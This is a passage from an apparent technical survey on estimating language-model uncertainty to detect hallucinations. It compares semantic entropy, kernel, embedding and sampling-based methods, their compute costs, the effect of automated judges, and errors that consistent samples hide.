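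Nikitin and colleagues' preferred kernel adds a step. They first link the answers in a graph, scoring each direction as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so answers that contradict each other are linked more weakly than answers that merely differ. They then compute the heat kernel, $K = e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the degree matrix minus the matrix of link weights. If heat starts on one answer and spreads along the links for a time $t$, the kernel gives the amount that reaches each of the others. If $t$ is very small, almost every answer counts as separate, and if it is too large, the entropy falls towards zero. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any clustering, a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly, so semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

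### Scoring one answer or one sentence

Lin and colleagues distinguish *uncertainty*, the spread of answers to a question, from *confidence* in one particular answer. An answer's degree divided by $m$ is a measure of confidence. If the first row of the table had a fourth sample, "1996", the three compatible answers would each score 0.5 and "1996" would score 0.25, whereas semantic entropy would be 1.39 nats for the whole question. In their tests, these confidence scores generally predicted the correctness of individual samples better than uncertainty did.

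Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen introduced in 2024, also scores a single answer. It measures how close the sampled answers are to that answer in meaning, giving more weight to the more probable samples. Unlike the graph measures, it needs the samples' token probabilities as well as their text.

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues (2023), applies the same idea to the sentences of a longer text. The user asks for the text several times, keeps one version and checks each of its sentences against the others. A sentence is probably safe if the other versions support it and suspect if they contradict it. *LUQ* (2024) points out that the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT compares only the kept version with the others, not the others with each other. SelfCheckGPT is simpler than the procedure Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies because it doesn't require inventing questions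 for each claim. But a true detail may get little support just because the other versions left it out.

The standard test for SelfCheckGPT is WikiBio, a set of 238 biographical passages that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences to be accurate. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) compared checks of this kind on WikiBio and on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The checks performed well on the biographies. In mathematics, they detected wrong solutions but had trouble recognizing correct ones. This may be partly because GPT-4o's solutions were at least partly wrong for 86% of the problems. The study measured performance by the area under a precision-recall curve, and with so many wrong solutions, even a useless score would look good at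 finding errors and bad at finding correct solutions by that measure.

### Clustering without an entailment model

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) keeps hard clusters but drops the entailment model. A sentence encoder turns each answer, together with the question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together. The standard K-medoids algorithm then groups the answers around a few chosen from among them, so each cluster has a representative that a person can read. The procedure tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any grouping with a loose cluster, and stops adding clusters when doing so barely improves the separation between them. The final step computes the usual probability-weighted entropy.

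Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, warn that sentence encoders may give high similarity to factually inconsistent statements on the same topic. They therefore multiply embedding similarity by a score for mutual entailment. Hoche and colleagues addressed the same problem by training their encoder to separate right answers from wrong ones.

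Another weakness of Raveendran and colleagues' procedure is that it always makes at least two clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical, so ten differently worded answers with the same meaning can't get an entropy of zero. This probably matters little when answers are a word or two long, because many samples will be identical, but it brings back some of the sensitivity to wording that semantic entropy was meant to remove.

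### No consistent winner

Results for kernel language entropy vary considerably between studies. Nikitin and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy and other baselines in 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets, and it did better in most of the comparisons. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five datasets, against 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). Raveendran and colleagues later used the same datasets with Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B, which Nikitin and colleagues had also tested. Kernel language entropy did worse than semantic entropy in eight of their ten cases.

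Raveendran and colleagues' measure had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead was tiny. It averaged 0.746 with Falcon, against 0.740 for semantic entropy, and 0.818 with LLaMA, against 0.815. The largest gap between the two measures on any dataset was 0.017, less than the stated margins of 0.02 to 0.04. The new measure also benefited from two settings tuned for AUROC on labelled answers, separately for each model and dataset. These results support the claim that an entailment model is unnecessary, but not that embeddings are better.

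Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, because they computed semantic entropy and kernel language entropy from the same ten samples and entailment judgements. They tested 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on questions about images.

| Measure | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | Average AUROC |
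|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

For P(True) here, the model sees only its own answer, without the alternatives. The highest token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the most uncertain point in one extra answer, sampled at a temperature of 1. It nearly matched kernel language entropy on short answers, where samples for multiple-choice questions fell into only about two clusters and the spread of meanings carried less information. On long answers it was barely better than chance, since whether a long answer is right depends little on any single token. Model size also mattered. For models with 26 billion parameters or more, P(True) beat kernel language entropy on long answers, 0.76 to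 0.72. Some of these test sets are small (the sentence-length one has 200 questions), so differences of a few hundredths in a single column are weak evidence.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering 46 measures, three models and four tasks. The tasks were answering short factual questions, writing long factual texts, staying faithful to a supplied document and refusing questions about things that don't exist. The models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters, are old, because the study relied on existing human labels for their outputs.

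No measure was reliable on all the tasks. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings of the measures using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For a fixed model, the average agreement between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so knowing the best measure for one task barely helps predict the best one for another. For a fixed task, agreement between models was higher, from 0.30 for refusals to 0.71 for long texts. The plain probability of the answer was among the strongest measures on average. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama, output length was the best signal of unfaithfulness to a document, with an AUROC of 0.75.

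Among measures that need only text, Agnimo and colleagues recommend eccentricity based on contradictions for short answers and long factual texts. Lin and colleagues had found entailment more useful than contradiction, so even this choice doesn't reliably hold across studies. Anyone choosing a measure should probably test a few that need little compute on their own application instead of adopting the one that scored best on a published benchmark.

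### When the judge of correctness is wrong

All of these comparisons depend on which answers are marked right. Usually a language model, or a formula that compares the answer with a reference, does the marking, and its mistakes can change the ranking of the measures.

The five invented answers from the first section have confidences of 0.9 (right), 0.8 (right), 0.7 (wrong), 0.6 (right) and 0.2 (wrong), which give an AUROC of 0.83. If a judge mistakenly marks the 0.9 answer as wrong, AUROC falls to 0.50, the same as guessing. If it mistakenly marks the 0.6 answer as wrong instead, AUROC rises to a perfect 1. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases, so the effect of its mistakes on AUROC depends on the confidence scores of the answers it mislabels.

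The errors of judges and uncertainty measures may be systematically correlated. Santilli and colleagues (2025), discussed in Ilia and Aziz's *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), found that answer length biases both. If a judge tends to reject long answers because they share a smaller fraction of their words with the reference, any measure that gives long answers low confidence will score better than it should.

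Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automated judges, but only 14 of those papers checked the judge against human labels. They then measured how the choice of judge affected results. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. Human annotators labelled the answers, and Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with automated judges ranging from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini.

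Bad judges could almost reverse the ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic confidence, the share of samples that don't contradict the answer, was the best measure by human labels, with an AUROC of 0.82. Ordinary entropy over strings was the worst, with 0.67. Under judges with an F1 below 0.3, semantic confidence dropped to an average rank of 6.3 out of seven, while ordinary entropy's AUROC rose by 0.29 and its average rank was 1.3.

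Better judges did less harm, but their errors still tended to hurt the most informative measures most. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and lost an average of 0.11 under judges with an F1 above 0.7. Semantic entropy, which ranked fourth at 0.76, lost only 0.03. Even a good judge can therefore make a large lead look small. Such errors also cast doubt on leads of one or two hundredths, such as the one for embedding-based clustering, although Ilia and Aziz didn't test embedding, graph or kernel measures.

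No measure was consistently best with human labels either. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, five measures came first at least once, and semantic entropy never did. On TriviaQA, semantic confidence was the best measure for both Qwen models and the worst for both Llama models. Each combination had only 100 questions, so some of this variation is noise.

Agnimo and colleagues found that their comparisons barely changed when they replaced one language-model judge with another. This suggests that the choice between those two judges matters little, but both could make the same mistakes. Ilia and Aziz recommend labelling some answers by hand and checking whether the automated judge ranks the uncertainty measures in the same order as the human labels. Checking only the judge's accuracy isn't enough, because judges with nearly the same F1 produced quite different rankings.

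## How many samples are needed and what they cost

Most of the experiments so far used ten samples per question. Extra samples make rare alternatives more likely to appear and the entropy estimate less noisy, but each one takes about as much compute as answering the question again. The right number therefore depends on how rare an alternative the user needs to catch and how much compute each answer takes.

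### The chance of missing an alternative

Suppose that a model gives a particular alternative answer with probability $p$. One sample misses it with probability $1-p$. The samples are independent, so the probability that all $N$ of them miss it is

$$\Pr(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^N$$

| Probability of the alternative | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
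|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

For rare answers, the last column is close to $3/p$, so finding an alternative that is half as likely takes about twice as many samples.

Missing a 1% alternative usually does little harm, since a model that gives one answer 99% of the time is about as consistent as its samples suggest. Missing a 20% alternative is more serious, because an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, but five samples will give an estimate of zero about a third of the time. The question then gets the same score as one to which the model always gives the same answer.

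### Why few samples understate the entropy

The discrete estimator underestimates entropy on average, even if every cluster has a good chance of appearing. If a model splits evenly between two answers, the true entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Two samples agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. The average rises to 0.58 with five samples and 0.64 with ten.

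The cause is the shape of the entropy function. The curve $-p \ln p$ bends downwards, so random errors in the estimated shares lower the result more than they raise it. The average loss for each cluster is roughly half the curvature, $1/p$, times the variance of its estimated share, $p(1-p)/N$. Adding this up over $K$ clusters gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{H}] \approx H - \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

The standard first-order correction, Miller–Madow, adds $(K-1)/(2N)$ to the estimate. The ten answers about Australia's capital formed three clusters, so the correction raises the entropy from 0.80 to 0.90 nats.

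$K$ should be the true number of meanings, but the user sees only those that appear in the samples. If all the samples agree, the observed $K$ is 1 and the correction is zero, so it can't help when a missed alternative matters most.

Small samples also make the score coarse. Five samples can form clusters in only seven ways, which give these entropies:

| Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
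| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

A test with hundreds of questions will therefore have many ties, and AUROC counts each tie as only half a win. Ten samples allow 39 different values.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that discrete semantic entropy underestimates the true value. They estimate how many meanings the model could produce, including unseen ones, and use that number to adjust the entropy for coverage, the share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already in the sample. A classic estimate of the missing share, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the fraction of samples whose meaning appears only once. In the Australian example, this estimate is 10%, because only Melbourne appears once.

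McCabe and colleagues report that the adjustment makes the entropy estimate more accurate. They also found that two estimates of the number of meanings, used on their own as scores, flagged wrong answers at least as well as many measures that are more complicated. Both estimates need only the text of the samples. But when five samples all match, any formula that uses only cluster sizes gives the same result whether the model almost always gives that answer or the samples matched by luck.

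### Using the probability outside the sample

Token probabilities can show how much of a model's output a set of samples covers. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. Two of the five sampled answers name George VI, with different capitalization, and the others are "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The five strings have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other. The probability-weighted estimator divides each string's probability by the total, so it gives both scenarios the same entropy, even though the samples in the second leave 60% of the output probability unexplored.

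Their alternative keeps the leftover probability. It spreads this share evenly over all the meanings under consideration, including a slot for "any other answer", and then computes the entropy. It also treats "queen elizabeth" as a vaguer answer that includes "queen elizabeth ii" instead of a rival to it. The result is 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second. (Bits come from base-2 logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats.)

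The method can also separate questions whose samples all agree. When asked who created Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B-Instruct answered Charles Dickens in every sample, but the right answer is Wilkie Collins. It also answered "albedo" in every sample when asked for the term for how much light a heavenly body reflects, which is correct. Semantic entropy was zero for both questions. The leftover probability was 0.20 for the wrong answer and 0.10 for the right one, and the new scores were 0.47 and 0.28 bits.

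Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared their score with seven others across ten older models and four datasets, using five samples per question. Their score did better in most of the comparisons, usually by a small margin. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.832 with Llama 2 7B and 0.804 with Falcon-40B-Instruct, compared with 0.817 and 0.786 for semantic entropy. The method needs token probabilities and short answers. Any particular long answer is improbable, so the samples would appear to miss nearly all the probability even if the unseen answers only reworded the sampled ones.

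### What ten samples cost

Ten samples require ten generations, on top of the answer the user sees. Clustering them takes between 18 and 90 entailment checks, because the algorithm checks each pair in both directions and compares 9 pairs if all the samples agree, or 45 if they all differ. For $N$ samples, the range is $2(N-1)$ to $N(N-1)$, so doubling the samples to 20 raises the maximum to 380. Skipping the second direction when the first one fails, or merging identical strings beforehand, reduces these numbers.

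How much compute the checks add depends on which model performs them. Kuhn and colleagues used a small entailment model and considered one comparison much faster than generating a single token with their 30-billion-parameter model. With a general-purpose model as judge, clustering short answers can take more compute than sampling them. If each check has a 100-token prompt, 90 checks require reading 9,000 tokens, whereas ten 20-token answers contain only 200.

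With reasoning models, generating the samples takes more compute than the entailment checks, rather than less. These models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and each sample needs its own chain because answers drawn after the same chain will mostly repeat its conclusion. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per sample, ten samples take 50,000 tokens. The entailment checks compare only the final answers, so they need no extra compute.

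Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait to about the time the slowest one takes, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Each additional sample also tends to help less. In mathematics, Del and colleagues gained 0.08 in AUROC by using eight samples instead of two. That gain may justify four times the computation for a medical question but not for a casual one.

### Raising the temperature

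Temperature affects how many alternative answers appear in a fixed number of samples. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and its two options have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the less likely answer has a probability of 0.06, and there is a 55% chance that it won't appear in ten samples. At a temperature of 2, its probability is 0.33, and that chance falls to 2%.

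A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable throughout the answer. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, samples became more varied but less accurate as the temperature rose, so an intermediate temperature of 0.5 worked best. The less accurate samples probably hurt because they add stray answers even to questions the model can answer, which makes those questions harder to tell from the ones it can't.

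The best sampling temperature varies with the model and the questions. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) compared temperatures of 1 and 2 with 16 samples per question. The higher temperature raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.59 to 0.69 for OPT-6.7B on CoQA, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.55 for LLaMA 3 8B Instruct on AmbigQA. Users who can set the temperature should therefore tune it for their model and type of question.

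### Beam search

Sampling short answers is also wasteful because many of the samples are identical. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30–50% of random samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long. They replaced random sampling with beam search, which extends a set of partial answers at each step and keeps the $M$ most probable results. This produces $M$ different strings, each weighted in proportion to its probability.

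One of their example questions is what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Ten random samples from Gemma 3 4B included several versions of "cancer" and "breast cancer" but never tuberculosis. Beam search did find tuberculosis, and the model gave it a probability of 0.154. By the formula above, ten samples would miss an answer with that probability 19% of the time. The model's main answer, breast cancer, was correct, so finding tuberculosis made a correct answer look less certain. Covering more of the model's distribution improves the ranking on average, but not in every case.

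Beam search exchanges random error for a fixed one, because it ignores everything outside the $M$ strings. Fadeeva and colleagues analyse this for a simple score, the average dissimilarity between the chosen answer and the alternatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error from $M$ random samples is at most $1/(2\sqrt{M})$, while the error from beam search is at most the probability it leaves out. Beam search is therefore sure to do better if the total probability $m_B$ of its strings satisfies

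$$m_B > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

For ten strings, the threshold is 0.842, and 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met it. The condition is stricter than necessary, and beam search also did better on average across the whole dataset.

The main experiments covered six small open models and six datasets. The metric was the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for always discarding the worst ones first. With ten candidates, beam search raised the ratio for the dissimilarity score from 0.505 to 0.543 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.477 to 0.478 with Qwen 3 8B. The reduction in the number of candidates needed is more impressive. On TriviaQA, beam search levelled off at around five candidates, while random sampling still scored lower with 15. On multiple-choice questions, two candidates were enough.

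Semantic entropy seemed to benefit more from beam search, with its average score for Gemma 3 4B rising from 0.401 with random samples to 0.472. However, Fadeeva and colleagues used the 2023 average over clusters for the random samples and the ordinary entropy formula for beam search, so part of this gain may come from the change in formula.

Beam search needs token probabilities and control over decoding, which many commercial services don't offer. Its advantage over sampling also became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, because long samples rarely repeat each other word for word. It is therefore unlikely to reduce the computation needed for long reasoning.

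### Steering samples towards new meanings

For sentences, different wording isn't enough, and the search has to aim for different meanings. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, start from one complete answer and look for the word whose replacement would change its meaning most. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the claim. The procedure has four steps:

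1. Use the entailment model's gradients to score how much each token contributes to the meaning, and which replacement would move it furthest towards a contradiction.
2. Combine these scores with the language model's own probability for the replacement, so that absurd substitutions rank low.
3. Make the highest-ranked substitution, keep the text before it, and let the language model write the rest.
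4. Repeat with the next substitution on the list.

Forcing a token makes an alternative look more common than it is. *Importance weights* correct for this by multiplying each answer's count by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the altered procedure. Here the ratio is the model's probability for the forced token. If the model would have written "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" 12% of the time, the forced Sydney answer counts 0.12 times as much as a freely sampled one. One answer of each kind would give an entropy of 0.69 nats if they counted equally, but 0.34 with the weights rescaled to add up to one, which is close to the 0.37 of a true 88/12 split.

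Aichberger and colleagues tested this on OPT models with ten answers per question. Compared with sampling each answer from scratch, reusing the start of the first answer reduced computation by at least 15% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 33% on CoQA and 21% on TriviaQA. On CoQA, the ten answers also formed 74% more clusters.

The extra clusters didn't always help. With the 30-billion-parameter model and the same entropy formula, AUROC on CoQA was 0.768 with the extra clusters and 0.767 with random samples. On TriviaQA it was 0.840 against 0.831. Only TruthfulQA showed a clear gain, from 0.864 to 0.927. Replacing the 2023 formula with the ordinary one had a far larger effect on TruthfulQA, raising AUROC from 0.438, which is worse than chance, to 0.864. That change needs no extra samples, so it should be tried before any special sampling method.

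Park and Cho steer the model while it writes. At each step they lower the score of any token that would make the unfinished answer resemble an earlier one:

$$\ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s) + \text{constant}$$

Here $S$ is the set of earlier answers, $E$ is the entailment probability averaged over both directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entailment model was first trained briefly on cut-off sentences so it could judge unfinished ones. Importance weights again correct the final estimate.

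With LLaMA 3 8B Instruct and 16 samples, steering raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA, from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.70 to 0.76 on AmbigQA. These gains are larger than those from token substitution in the earlier study, although the margins of error, 0.02 to 0.04, are wide. With Park and Cho's own version of token substitution, the AUROC for the same model was 0.74, 0.79 and 0.77, respectively.

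"Efficient" in their title refers to the number of samples, but using fewer samples may not reduce computation. Each answer depends on all the earlier ones, so the samples can't be generated in parallel, and every token requires new entailment judgements. If the procedure considers 20 candidate tokens, a single token of the sixteenth answer requires comparing 300 pairs, whereas clustering ten finished answers requires comparing at most 45.

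Steering can also make the model produce nonsense. Asked for one way to measure the Hubble constant, LLaMA gave two different methods across eight ordinary samples. Eight steered samples added a third, based on the cosmic microwave background, but four of the eight were nonsensical, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". The weights should make such answers count for little, but generating them still takes compute.

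### Stopping early

With a fixed sample size, easy questions get as many samples as hard ones. A simple adaptive rule is to draw three samples, stop if they agree, and otherwise continue to ten. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, this rule uses an average of four samples. If it splits 60/40, the average is eight, but there is a 28% chance that the first three agree and the rule stops with an entropy estimate of zero. Ten samples would all agree less than 1% of the time, so the adaptive rule misses some confabulations that always drawing ten would catch.

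A better rule would account for the uncertainty in the entropy estimate itself. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to calculate the entropy's mean and variance from the samples so far. The basic version uses only the cluster labels and assumes that the number of possible meanings is known. Extensions add the probabilities of the sampled strings and drop that assumption.

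Suppose there are two possible meanings, and every split between them is equally plausible beforehand. After five samples with the same meaning, the expected entropy is 0.35 nats, and after ten it is 0.25, whereas the usual discrete estimator gives zero both times. A system could keep sampling until the estimate's variance is small enough, or until the entropy is clearly above or below its threshold for declining a question. The estimate depends on the prior assumptions, especially after only two or three samples. Park and Cho also describe stopping when the estimate becomes stable, but they used 16 samples throughout their comparison, so they did not measure how many samples this would save.

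Adaptive stopping needs only the model's text output, so it suits commercial models better than beam search or steering does. It makes sampling partly sequential, so drawing samples in small batches is a reasonable compromise when a user is waiting for an answer.

### Predicting the entropy without sampling

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which reduce computation even further. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They sampled answers to a set of questions, computed the semantic entropy of each question, and trained the probe to predict whether it was high or low. The trained probe needs only the hidden states from a single run, so it adds close to no computation per question.

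Training the probes doesn't require labels for right and wrong answers, because they learn to predict the entropy. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes transferred to new kinds of question better than probes trained directly on correctness. Poor transfer is still the main risk, as it was for the embedding regression that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

The probe still requires sampling, but during training instead of for each user question. Training it on a thousand questions with ten samples each takes 10,000 generations, and it saves as many over a thousand user questions that would otherwise need ten samples each. A new model needs a new probe because its hidden states are different. Using the method requires access to those states, which in practice only the developer or a user of an open model has. And since the probe learns to imitate semantic entropy, even a perfect one would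 give a low uncertainty score to an error that the model repeats in every sample.

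## Errors that agreement hides

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.97. Ten samples will all contain that answer about 74% of the time, since $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, and the discrete semantic entropy will then be zero. Drawing more samples barely helps, because the true entropy of a 97/3 split is only 0.13 nats, and it would be the same if the 97% answer were right. *Position* argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are with each other, not whether they are correct, so they may create a false sense of safety.

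### Why a model repeats a mistake

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for confabulations only, and they state that it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. They exclude errors with three causes:

- **Misconceptions in the training data.** If most of the text about a subject repeats the same false claim, a model that imitates the text well will repeat it too.
- **Systematic failures of reasoning or generalization.** A model might average the two speeds whenever it has to find the average speed of a round trip. For 30 km/h out and 60 km/h back it would answer 45 in every sample, but the right answer is 40.
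- **Training rewards.** Developers often train models to produce answers that score well with human raters or automated graders. If the graders prefer a pleasing falsehood, training makes that falsehood more probable.

Samples alone can't show which cause is at work, because all three produce the same agreement.

Farquhar and colleagues still concluded that confabulations were a main source of error, because semantic entropy outperformed embedding regression even though embedding regression can also detect errors that aren't confabulations. This evidence is indirect, since embedding regression may have been a weak detector.

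### How common consistent errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong answer as a consistent error only if all 16 answers meant the same.

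Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large model makes 10 of each. The large model makes half as many errors, but the share that sampling can't reveal rises from a quarter to a half.

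The low temperature probably inflates the counts of consistent errors. In the earlier example of an 80/20 split at a temperature of 1, fifteen samples would all agree less than 4% of the time, compared with 40% at a temperature of 0.5. Some of these consistent errors would therefore have shown up as disagreement under the settings Farquhar and colleagues used. But the temperature was the same for all nine models, so it doesn't obviously explain why only the inconsistent errors became rarer in larger models.

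Tan and colleagues also tested how well various scores detect each kind of error. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, all consistent errors in one and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions. Each probe was trained on one set of questions to predict whether an answer is wrong, then tested on the other.

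| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy could not detect the consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected them for their agreement. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, AUROC can't exceed 0.5, and it is lower if the samples for some right answers disagree. The other scores also got worse, which is more informative because none of them measures agreement between samples. Consistent errors seem to resemble right answers in their token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in the model's hidden states.

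Some models make such errors very often. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Google's Gemma3-1B on five sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Its accuracy was between 40% and 65%, but the semantic entropy of five sampled answers was close to zero on all five sets. About half of the model's answers were wrong, and almost none of those looked uncertain. The accuracies are rough because the study used at most 50 questions per set.

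A model can also be confidently wrong about something it is able to answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in three steps:

1. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and in all of five samples.
2. They put an introduction before each question and kept the cases in which the greedy answer became wrong. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a difficult test.
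3. They measured the model's certainty about the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. These percentages don't show how common confident errors are in ordinary use, because they cover only errors caused by a changed introduction. The student introduction describes Alice as the smarter of the two and has Bob answer the questions, so some of the wrong answers may imitate a weaker student. But the child's introduction gives no such hint about who is answering, and it also produced confident errors.

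### When disagreement isn't an error

High entropy can also mislead, because a model can be uncertain without lacking knowledge. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) illustrate this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* with a question from AmbigQA, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, depending on what the user means. Other questions are clear but have several right answers, such as one asking for a component of the fire triangle, which could be heat, fuel or oxygen. Rewriting the question can resolve the first kind of ambiguity but not the second.

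Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give exact definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Let $p^*_k$ be the true probability of meaning $k$ as an answer to the question, and $p_k$ the model's probability for it. Total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p^*_k}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

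The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true answers, which would remain even for a perfect model. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Better training could in principle reduce this part to zero.

If a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. High entropy then reliably indicates high epistemic uncertainty, because if no answer is very probable, the right one isn't either. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty on a single question. Tomov and colleagues prove only that it usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model performs well on average. The wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 is an exception. It leaves at most 0.03 for the right answer,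 so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 3.5 nats.

High entropy is also an unreliable warning when a question has several right answers. For a question asking for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, Tomov and colleagues put the true probabilities at 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The table compares three invented models.

| Probability of Elsa | Probability of Anna | Entropy (nats) | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
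|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The first two models have the same entropy, but only the first matches the true distribution. The third has the lowest entropy and the highest epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the same distribution could match the true one exactly for one question and be far from it for another. More samples don't help, because they only make the estimate of the model's distribution more precise.

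However, the third model almost always outputs "Elsa", which is correct. A user who needs the name of one princess has no reason to distrust that answer. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense measures whether the model reproduces the whole range of right answers, not whether the answer the user receives is wrong.

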